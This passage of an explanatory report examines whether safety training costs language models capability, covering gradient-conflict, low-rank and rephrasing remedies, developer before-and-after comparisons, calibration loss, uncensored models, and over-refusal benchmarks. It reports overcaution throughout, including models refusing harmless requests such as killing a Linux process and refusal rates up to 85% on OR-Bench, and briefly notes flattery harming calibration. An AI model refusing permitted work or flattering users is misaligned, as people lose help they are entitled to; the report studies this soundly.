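The Safety Tax experiment assumes that a developer first teaches a model to reason and then trains it on refusals alone. Huang and colleagues call this a simplified version of how DeepSeek made R1. In a footnote, they quote DeepSeek's description of a final reinforcement learning stage that was meant to make R1 more helpful and harmless "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Continued practice at reasoning can repair damage as it occurs, much as OpenAI's old training text did for InstructGPT, but a stage that contains only refusals lacks this protection.

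Huang and colleagues added safety training after reasoning training, an order that Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) describe as standard in modern development in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. Xue and Mirzasoleiman say that developers may use either example answers or reinforcement learning for the safety stage, but Huang and colleagues used only example answers and acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

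Sun and colleagues provide some evidence on reinforcement learning. As baselines for their own method, they trained three models distilled from R1 with PPO, which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, and with GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several answers to the same request. They rewarded only safe answers. They then averaged each model's scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

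| Model | Before | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 45.94% | 44.09% | 44.21% |
| 7B student | 65.50% | 62.10% | 61.75% |
| 14B student | 73.35% | 72.21% | 72.49% |

These losses range from 0.9 to 3.8 points, compared with the 30.91 points that s1.1-32B lost after training on direct refusals. The models and tests were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, PPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 44.0% to 83.5%, with a loss of 3.4 points. A developer that uses reinforcement learning may therefore lose much less performance than the Safety Tax experiment suggests.

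### When safety and reasoning conflict

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Each step calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that measure how quickly the model's error would grow if each parameter increased on its own. It then multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Safety examples produce one gradient, g_s, and reasoning examples produce another, g_r.

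Sun and colleagues calculate how much reasoning performance a safety step costs:

loss of reasoning per step ≈ −η × ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula leaves out terms proportional to η², which are small when the steps are small. Apart from these terms, the safety step improves reasoning if the inner product is positive, has no effect if it is zero, and harms reasoning if it is negative. A negative inner product means the two kinds of training push the parameters in conflicting directions.

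Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.5, 1). The inner product is (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 1) = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the safety step reduces reasoning performance by about 0.005 units because it raises the first parameter, which reasoning training would lower. The second parameter affects only safety.

To prevent the loss, Sun and colleagues remove the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient:

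corrected g_s = g_s − (min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

Here ‖g_r‖² is the inner product of g_r with itself, which is 1 in the example. The corrected gradient is (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0), or (0, 1), so the safety step now changes only the second parameter. If the original inner product had been positive or zero, the formula would have left the safety gradient unchanged.

The correction slows safety training. In the example, the original step would reduce the safety error by about 1.25η and the corrected step by about η, so training makes 20% less progress per step. The slowdown can be much larger. If g_s were (−1, 0.1), the corrected gradient would be (0, 0.1), and the corrected step would make only about 1% as much progress as the original.

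Sun and colleagues limit this sacrifice by calculating g_r only from the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety training but protects reasoning less, because a corrected step can still harm the kinds of reasoning in the examples they leave out.

Even a perfect correction does not guarantee that reasoning will survive intact, because it removes only the part of the loss that is proportional to η. Sun and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the total remaining loss is at most

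(L/2) × the sum over all steps of η² × ‖corrected g_s + β × g_r‖²

where L measures how sharply the reasoning gradient can change and β is the weight on reasoning training. A developer who halved the learning rate and took twice as many steps would halve this limit if the gradients stayed the same size, but it would not reach zero. Their claim that the method "effectively" eliminates the safety tax is therefore stronger than their proof.

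Gradient conflict could explain why direct refusals did so much damage. Training on a one-line thought makes the model more likely to stop thinking early, while training on mathematics makes it less likely to. A refusal with several paragraphs of reasoning should produce less conflict. Huang and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this explanation is a guess.

### Smaller changes to the model

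Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to avoid the conflict by restricting how much of the model safety training could change. They used the same DirectRefusal examples as Huang and colleagues but trained with low-rank adaptation, the cheap tuning method that Sernau had praised in the Google memo. It adds to each table of parameters, W, the product of two much smaller tables:

new W = W + (α / r) × B × A

The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which W can change, and α sets the size of the change. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns means adjusting 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. When the researchers let training adjust every parameter of a 14-billion-parameter model, they estimated that most layers changed in about 40 to 100 directions.

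Safety training with rank-1 updates made three models distilled from R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and the models kept most of their reasoning performance. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding, while the smallest model improved somewhat.

This result complicates the explanation based on short thinking. The examples were the same short refusals that had halved the accuracy of s1.1-32B, so short refusals do not necessarily make a model worse at mathematics. They seem to do so when the training method also lets them change how the model handles unrelated problems.

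Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified linear model. If the rank is high enough to learn the new task, they show that the error on the old task is at most about

C × (surplus directions / directions the old ability uses)

where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. With one surplus direction, an ability spread over about 118 directions loses less than 1% of C, while one concentrated in 1.2 directions can lose 83%. They argue that refusing is simple enough to need very few directions, while reasoning is complex and uses many. The theory assumes that the two tasks depend on entirely separate features of the input, which is unlikely to be exactly true of a real model. It did correctly predict that the method would work less well for a simpler ability. When they applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that followed instructions but had no reasoning training,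 it no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness.

Xie and colleagues had less success when they trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with a memory-saving version of low-rank adaptation. The model's average reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8% to 58.0%, but its scores on three safety tests did not change at all. It kept its reasoning ability because the training taught it almost nothing about refusing. The learning rate, a fifth of the one they used for full tuning, may have been too low.

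### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety examples damage reasoning because their wording differs from the model's own. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rephrase each thought and refusal in its own words before training on them. If a rephrased passage is too long, or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original wording.

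They tested the method on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, three sets of about 1,000 safety examples each. The reasoning score is an average over four tests, and the safety score is the average share of safe answers on three. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% for reasoning and 38.3% for safety.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rephrased | Safety, original wording | Safety, rephrased |
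|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rephrasing improved reasoning scores in every case and made little difference to safety, but the models still scored 9 to 16 points below the original for reasoning. When s1.1-32B was trained on DirectRefusal, its reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original wording and to 60.1% with the rephrased wording. The loss disappeared only when the researchers combined rephrasing with low-rank training, which gave the smaller model 59.2% for reasoning and 98.7% for safety.

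In another test, they trained the model on 600 examples and varied how many were rephrased. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rephrased to 66.4% with all of them rephrased. This supports their explanation, but a reasoning model that rephrases a one-line thought may also make it longer, so the gains could come from longer thinking as well as more familiar wording.

The experiment with s1.1-32B is also a partial check on the original Safety Tax result. Both studies used the same model and safety examples, and nearly the same training settings. After training on direct refusals, the model scored about 35% on GPQA in both studies. On MATH500, it scored 74.4% in the later study and 48.8% in the earlier one, so the measured loss in mathematics differed by more than 25 points. Tiansheng Huang worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

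*ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a related approach, in which researchers steer a model towards refusal and the model then generates its own safety reasoning. The paper reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning ability for Qwen3 models and models distilled from R1.

### Results from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters

Sun and colleagues combined several of these remedies in their method, SAVeR². They first trained each model on 100 examples of reasoned refusals, then used reinforcement learning with the gradient correction on a mixture of safety and reasoning tasks. GPT-4o graded the safety answers on how well the model had assessed the danger, whether its reasoning and answer were harmless and consistent with each other, and whether the answer was useful. The general scores below are averages over the same five tests used in the comparison with PPO and GRPO.

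| Model | General score before | General score after | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 45.94% | 47.39% | 30.98% | 82.66% |
| 7B student | 65.50% | 64.82% | 44.03% | 92.80% |
| 14B student | 73.35% | 73.84% | 65.80% | 94.28% |

On average, the models became much safer and lost almost no performance, but some individual scores fell more. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, meaning it solved ten fewer of the 166 problems. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

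The gradient correction accounts for only part of the success. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500 and solved two fewer problems on LiveCodeBench. The model's loss on coding was therefore much larger than any loss the correction prevented.

They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its share of safe answers on the Beyond Safe Answers test rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of its reasoning that the test rated safe rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about long mathematical reasoning, which direct refusals had damaged in smaller models.

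The method's larger drawback was that it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused an average of 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after SAVeR². When they added harmless requests to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, but the share of safe answers to harmful requests also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%. The safety scores in their main comparison match those of the version that refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

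Xie and colleagues found the same problem with much less training. Training s1.1-7B on only ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%. The model then refused 48% of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest, up from none before the training. The full R1-ACT set also includes harmless requests that the model should answer. A model trained on all 959 of its examples refused 19% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while one trained on ten harmful examples from the same set refused 56%.

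## Developers' own comparisons of models before and after tuning

The academic experiments on the safety tax mostly used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many added safety training as a separate stage. Companies that sell chatbots can train larger models and mix safety examples with other training. Some have published their own before-and-after comparisons, which suggest whether such heavy losses also occur in commercial models.

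Most of these comparisons set a finished chat model against its base model, which combines two effects:

released − base = (helpful-only − base) + (released − helpful-only)

A helpful-only model is a developer's internal version, tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse. Suppose that on the same test the base model scores 60, the helpful-only model 75 and the released model 72. Tuning as a whole has added 12 points, but safety training has lowered the score by 3. Someone who sees only the base and released scores would conclude that safety training had not lowered the score.

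### Anthropic's models of 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained chat models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained its models to be harmless as well as helpful, whereas OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. Crowd workers chatted with a model and compared two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower.

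Bai and colleagues tested the models before and after RLHF on seven sets of questions, including MMLU and HellaSwag. RLHF lowered the average scores of the small models. It raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompts contained no worked examples, and made little difference when they did. The larger models did not improve on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. The researchers called the gains "alignment bonuses" and answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models.

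The researchers suggest that larger models learn new behaviour more efficiently and forget less of what they knew. But two features of the study may have exaggerated the effect of size. The crowd workers had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better. The researchers also listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

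Model size can't be the whole explanation. The 32-billion-parameter models in the Safety Tax experiment lost a great deal of performance, and so did OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model before the company mixed old training text back in. OpenAI's largest losses were on reading comprehension and translation tests that Anthropic's average did not include. The choice of tests and the training method probably matter at least as much as model size.

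The gains were also modest. Anthropic trained models to write Python, then gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation that contained hardly any code. The larger models improved on HumanEval, the programming test, but a base code model with a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF models. If a few examples can replace the training, RLHF probably taught the model to recognise what it was being asked to do and did little to improve its programming.

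Earlier in the project, training for harmlessness led many of the models to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that" to every provocation, which is much easier to learn than being useful. The data added to the problem because crowd workers had picked the more harmful reply, which taught the models what to avoid but gave them few examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

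They also measured how strongly the two goals conflict, using the reward models that grade answers. They trained these with

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

where λ sets how heavily mistakes about harmlessness count. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy at predicting which reply people found more helpful by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger models were better at learning both goals together. This is closer to a measurement of what harmlessness costs than the benchmark scores are, though a reward model only judges answers and does not write them.

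### Helpful-only models

Anthropic also trained models on the helpfulness data alone. Crowd workers found these far easier to provoke into harmful answers than the models trained on both kinds of data, which were still very helpful. In a later study, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic started with helpful-only models and trained them to be harmless. A developer that works in this order already has both models it needs to measure the safety tax and only has to give them the same tests.

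A helpful-only model could score higher on a test about dangerous biology simply because it answers questions that the released model refuses. A gap in mathematics or ordinary programming would be much better evidence that safety training had made the released model less able, provided the evaluators also counted how many questions each version refused.

Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model unless the developer gives them the helpful-only version. Comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5 would not be a substitute, because it would measure only the effect of the guardrails around their shared model and miss any effect of safety training on the model itself.

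### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a large commercial model with its base model. OpenAI tested both versions on the multiple-choice parts of exams designed for people, including school-leaving exams and sommelier tests. On average, the base model scored 73.7% and the RLHF version scored 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from its original training and that RLHF did not significantly affect it.

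Unlike InstructGPT, GPT-4 had learned to refuse. During RLHF, OpenAI used other copies of GPT-4 to grade each answer against written rules. OpenAI rewarded the model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. An early version of GPT-4 refused to help someone find cheap cigarettes, whereas a later one warned about smoking and then suggested duty-free shops and discount websites. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

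The exam scores therefore cover a model with real safety training, and they rule out a large overall loss on this kind of question. Safety training could still have lowered the average by a few points if helpfulness training raised it by the same amount. That seems less likely here than on many tests, because OpenAI's prompts contained worked examples with explanations. With these, even the base model could answer in the expected form, which removes much of the usual advantage of a tuned model. The large Anthropic models had also gained little from RLHF when their prompts contained examples.

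An average can also hide losses on some exams if scores on others rise. In the academic experiments, the largest losses occurred when reasoning models, which had learned to think at length, were trained on very short refusals. OpenAI's exams could not have revealed that kind of damage because GPT-4 was not a reasoning model.

RLHF greatly improved the base model's results on another test, TruthfulQA, which consists of questions to which many people would give a popular but false answer, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. Before RLHF, the model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not check whether questions from the test were in the RLHF data.

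### Calibration

OpenAI did find one clear loss after tuning, in calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read the confidence from the probability that the model assigns to each letter. OpenAI did this with part of MMLU and found that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated and the tuned version was significantly worse.

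*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the calibration of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its confidence averaged 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. If a hospital's software sent answers to a doctor only when the model's confidence was below 90%, the doctor would not see 7 errors from GPT-4 and 45 from GPT-3.5 in every 100 answers given with 96% confidence. Because these are two different models, the figures do not show the effect of tuning.

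Researchers often summarise calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, its accuracy matches its confidence, so that group adds nothing to the calibration error. If it gives another 40 with 80% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%, the gap is 0.2. That group makes up 0.4 of all the answers, so the total error is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08.

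RLHF probably does this damage because it rewards different behaviour from pretraining. If A is the correct answer to 70% of questions of a certain type and B to the other 30%, a base model lowers its average prediction loss by matching those frequencies. Its loss is 0.61 if it gives A a probability of 70%, and 0.93 if it gives A 95%. If training instead gives one point for each correct answer, a model that picks A 70% of the time scores an average of 0.58, while one that always picks A scores 0.70. Training for reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty, though the KL penalty limits this somewhat. Bai and colleagues noted that models trained with reinforcement learning typically have a much narrower range of outputs.

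*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF still harm calibration, even when they improve accuracy. The paper cites research showing that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. It also attributes poor calibration to flattery, since a model may adjust its confidence to agree with the user, and to benchmarks that encourage blind guessing by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

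None of these causes involves refusing harmful requests. A developer who rewarded a model only for being helpful would face the same difficulty, so the loss of calibration is good evidence of an alignment tax but very weak evidence of a safety tax. The loss matters more to a programmer who uses GPT-4's probabilities to filter out uncertain answers than to someone chatting with it, who sees only its words.

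Developers may be able to repair the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers further tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, on correct examples from seven tasks. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, they used the model's own correct answers. This brought the average calibration error down to 0.034. The model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one about 88% of the time. More reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because it made the model more accurate.

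### The unicorn drawings

Another widely repeated piece of evidence about GPT-4 concerns a drawing of a unicorn. Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research, had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, reports their experiments with that early version. Bubeck also described the experiments in a talk at MIT, which the blog post *GPT4 experiments* dates to 22 March 2023. In one of them, he asked the model to draw a unicorn. GPT-4 could produce only text, so it had to write code that another program would turn into a picture.

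According to Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models*, Bubeck said in a presentation of the paper that the drawings got significantly worse after OpenAI aligned the model for safety. Few people outside OpenAI could have made that comparison. The exam scores don't contradict his claim, because a model could get worse at writing drawing code while still answering multiple-choice questions correctly.

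But one drawing task is very weak evidence of the cause, because OpenAI was changing the model in several ways during those months. Its exam results alone come from at least three versions of GPT-4, dated from December 2022 to March 2023. A worse unicorn in a later version could result from safety training, helpfulness training or some other change. The drawings also vary by chance, since a model can respond to the same request with a good drawing one time and a poor one the next.

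A convincing test would compare a released model with a helpful-only version from the same stage of development. Each model would make several attempts at many different drawings, and people would rate them without knowing which model had made them. If only the released model drew badly, safety training would be the likely cause. Bubeck's account is a good reason to run such a test, but it doesn't establish what the result would be.

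### An R1 that answers censored questions

Open-weight models let outsiders study the question by loosening a restricted model. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, did this with DeepSeek-R1. The original model answered questions on topics sensitive in China with the Communist Party's official line. Perplexity retrained it to answer them directly and named the result R1 1776. TBPN Digest's *Perplexity open-sources r1-1776, a uncensored DeepSeek r1 variant* (2025) dates the release to 18 February 2025.

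The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored replies. Perplexity called finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to these prompts one of its biggest challenges, and it has not disclosed exactly where the answers came from. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects, and people and AI judges assessed how often the model evaded them. Perplexity reported that the model now dealt with these subjects fully and without bias.

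Perplexity reports in its model card for *R1 1776* that the retrained model performed "on par with the base R1 model" on multiple mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Perplexity takes this as evidence that removing the censorship did not harm the model's reasoning. The result also counts against the idea that censorship had been suppressing R1's reasoning, because removing it should then have raised the scores.

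This second reading has limits. Perplexity trained the model further but did not undo DeepSeek's earlier training, so damage from that training could have survived. The censorship also covered only a narrow set of political subjects. DeepSeek's training against harmful answers about crime or weapons, which Perplexity did not set out to remove, might affect a model differently. Perplexity also ran the tests on its own product and had an incentive to present it as free of side effects.

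Tuning made the model much more useful to people asking about censored events, who got answers where R1 had given slogans. People using it to solve equations should have noticed no difference.

### Uncensored models on the leaderboard

In 2023, some advocates of uncensored models thought public rankings had already shown that these models outperformed aligned ones. Analytics India Magazine made that claim in a headline, citing the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. It reported that Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored was among the top models there and was "competing with LLaMa and Falcon".

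The uncensored model should instead be compared with the ordinary Wizard-Vicuna-13B, which has the same base model and the same training data except for the refusals. Analytics India Magazine gives no score for either model. LLaMA is a particularly poor substitute for an aligned model because it is a base model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything. If a tuned model beats it, the reason may be instruction tuning. Falcon came from another developer with its own data and methods, so a difference between it and Wizard-Vicuna could have many causes.

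Even comparing the two versions of Wizard-Vicuna would not fully isolate the effect of removing refusals, because deleting them from the training set also makes the set smaller and changes its mix of subjects. A careful experimenter would replace each refusal with a harmless example of similar length, train both versions several times, and check that the difference between the versions was larger than the difference between repeated runs.

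The article's other evidence is no stronger. OpenAI found that after RLHF, GPT-4 was equally accurate on the exams and did better on TruthfulQA, and only its calibration got worse. The article instead cites the GPT-4 report as showing that accuracy and factuality were much better before RLHF. GPT-4 also won most of its comparisons with LIMA, the model tuned on 1,000 examples. The article says LIMA outperformed GPT-4 in 43% of cases, a figure that includes ties, and suggests that RLHF may therefore have been holding ChatGPT back.

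### The argument for a negative alignment tax

Some alignment researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post written shortly after OpenAI released its o1 models, argues that the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that alignment makes a system more capable. It defines the tax as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. People who use the term often treat zero as the best possible outcome, since a developer would then have no reason to choose the unaligned system. If the tax were negative, developers would adopt the safer method just to remain competitive.

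The authors' main example is RLHF, a technique developed for alignment that also makes models more useful. It makes a model's answers less toxic, and every major AI company uses it, including some that the authors suspect care little about alignment. They point out that GPT-4 is better aligned and far more useful than its base model, and they quote Bai and colleagues on the gains in large models.

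A commenter replied that this credits safety with the effect of something else. Raters usually prefer answers that are both helpful and harmless, so RLHF improves both. The commenter thought that if a company told raters to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably become more capable, not less. Users already complain about refusals.

The authors answered that some techniques inherently improve both alignment and ability, and that RLHF is the best example. They thought it was a stretch to count refusals as a lack of ability, given the many other differences between GPT-4 and its base model.

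The commenter has the stronger argument about safety training. Anthropic has trained helpful-only models, so a company can do helpfulness training without the rest. The realistic alternative to a released chatbot is therefore a helpful-only chatbot, not a base model. Most of the improvement from GPT-4's base model to ChatGPT could come from helpfulness training, and the authors offer no comparison that rules this out. Helpfulness training could even explain the improvement in truthfulness. Anthropic's models also did better on TruthfulQA after RLHF, and Bai and colleagues presume this was because they had told crowd workers that lying isn't helpful.

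The post's other example is o1, which was more capable than earlier models and, on one measure, about four times better at resisting attempts to get around its safety training. The post attributes this to a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning. Reasoning can let a model consider whether a request is dangerous before it answers, but it doesn't make a model safe by itself. The Qwen model in the Safety Tax experiment gave far more harmful answers after it learned to reason.

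Other commenters objected to the definition. One argued that money spent on alignment is still a tax if the company could have bought more ability by spending it elsewhere. Another pointed out that alignment research might make today's products more useful on average while a safe version of a very powerful future system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors accepted this last point, and they concede in the post that some choices will still trade performance against alignment. They claim that a better technique can improve both compared with the old one. A company that adopts such a technique still has to decide how often its model should refuse, and each extra refusal of a harmless request makes the model less useful.

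## Tests of how often models refuse harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses harmless requests is less useful, even if safety training has left its abilities intact. To measure how often this happens, researchers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or subject. Llama 2, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Linux process.

A test made up only of harmless requests would give full marks to a model that also explained how to build a bomb. Researchers therefore pair the harmless requests with harmful ones on similar subjects and calculate two rates:

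compliance rate = harmless requests answered / all harmless requests

refusal rate = harmful requests refused / all harmful requests

A model that refuses everything scores 0% for complying with harmless requests and 100% for refusing harmful ones. A model that answers everything gets the reverse, so both average 50%. To do well on both measures, a model has to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

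A developer can make a model refuse more harmful requests by making it more cautious, but it will usually refuse more harmless ones too. Making the model better at telling the two apart can increase refusals of harmful requests while reducing refusals of harmless ones. People who complain that safety makes chatbots useless tend to assume that developers can only make models more cautious.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

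Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, from 2023, has 450 prompts. It pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar-sounding unsafe ones, so both excessive caution and unsafe answers lower a model's score.

The leading models now score highly on XSTest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collects scores from HELM, a set of tests run at Stanford. In November 2025, six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, a range of about 18 prompts out of 450. The same models differed far more on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. Both scored 0.97 on XSTest, so GPT-5's much stricter handling of harmful requests did not visibly lower its score on that test.

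XSTest can still show when a model has been crudely trained, as it did with the model that Xie and colleagues trained on ten short refusals. But it can no longer distinguish between good commercial models, so comparing them requires harder questions.

OR-Bench, from 2024, is much harder. It contains about 80,000 prompts, including sensitive but harmless ones that models tend to refuse and a separate set of toxic ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a smaller public sample, with answers from 26 models to 150 prompts of each kind. A simple program grades these answers by looking for stock refusal phrases, so it could miss a refusal in unusual wording or mistake a useful answer that opens with an apology for a refusal. With only 150 prompts of each kind, the margin of error for a model that answers half of them is about 8 percentage points either way.

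### Open models that refuse more

OR-Bench gives models harmless prompts, and a higher score means that the model answered more of them. If closed models were unusually restrictive, they should score lower than open ones. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on safety, security and privacy, gives OR-Bench results for 20 models, some of which are in the table.

| Model | Weights | OR-Bench | XSTest |
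|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | closed | 97.95 | 84.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 95.00 | 90.22 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 92.57 | 90.22 |
| Gemini 3 | closed | 91.21 | 88.89 |
| Claude 4.5 | closed | 80.74 | 80.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 77.18 | 92.44 |
| Grok 4.1 | closed | 67.40 | 92.00 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 65.88 | 93.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 61.03 | 92.22 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | open | 38.49 | 92.44 |
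| Claude 3.5 | closed | 20.32 | 91.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 14.78 | 92.22 |

Among the 20 models in this sample, the open-weight ones were more likely to refuse harmless requests than the closed ones. The eight closed models average 73 on OR-Bench, and the 12 open-weight models average 49. Five of the open-weight models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which lowers the open-weight average, but weighting each open-model developer equally raises it only to 58.

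The differences between developers are much larger than the difference between the two groups. Llama 3.3 answered nearly everything, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused about 85% of the prompts. The five Qwen3.5 models range from 4 to 122 billion parameters, yet all scored between 36 and 44. Size evidently had little effect on how often they refused, so their shared tuning is a more likely cause.

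Newer models do not consistently refuse less. Claude's score rose from 20 to 81 between versions 3.5 and 4.5, but Grok's fell from 98 to 67 between versions 3 and 4.1, and GPT-5 scored 27 points below GPT-4o. The move towards answering more, which OpenAI and Meta announced in 2025, mostly concerned controversial subjects, so a model can answer more questions about politics while refusing more questions about chemicals.

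These figures don't measure how often a model refuses in ordinary use, because OR-Bench concentrates on prompts that tend to provoke refusals. If one request in a thousand were of this kind, a model that refused 85% of them would wrongly refuse less than 0.1% of all requests. The 85% rate matters far more to a toxicologist, whose questions may nearly all be of this kind.

The scores in the XSTest column are also hard to interpret. Most are exact fractions of 450 (Claude 4.5's is 364/450), which suggests that *aiXamine* graded answers to the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones. A low score could therefore mean that a model answered too many harmful prompts or refused too many harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.96 in Stanford's version of the test, so the grading or the set-up must also have differed.

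If an open-weight model refuses too much, its users can retrain it, which is an advantage over closed models. Hartford did this in 2023, and Perplexity did it on a larger scale with R1. Without retraining, however, gpt-oss-120b is more restrictive on this test than any of the closed models.

### Combining the two rates

Buyers often want a single score, which requires testers to decide how much weight to give a wrongful refusal compared with a harmful answer. FORTRESS, a test of requests related to national security and public safety, shows how much this weighting matters. It pairs each adversarial prompt, written to get around a model's safeguards, with a harmless one. According to Scale Labs, which runs the test, a panel of language models grades the answers against criteria written for each prompt, which is more reliable than looking for keywords.

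*FORTRESS* reports a risk score, which measures how much potentially harmful content a model produces, and an over-refusal score. Lower is better for both. The last two columns below combine them as

combined score = w × (100 − risk) + (1 − w) × (100 − over-refusal)

where w is the weight on avoiding harm.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
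| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 41.4 |

With equal weights on avoiding harm and avoiding over-refusal, o1 ranks first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes it once the weight on avoiding harm (w) rises above about 0.69. A heavy weight on avoiding harm also makes pairing the two measures less effective at penalizing excessive refusal. A model that refused every request would have a risk of 0 and an over-refusal score of 100. Its combined score would be 50 with equal weights, below all four models, but 75 with w at 0.75, far above Gemini and R1.

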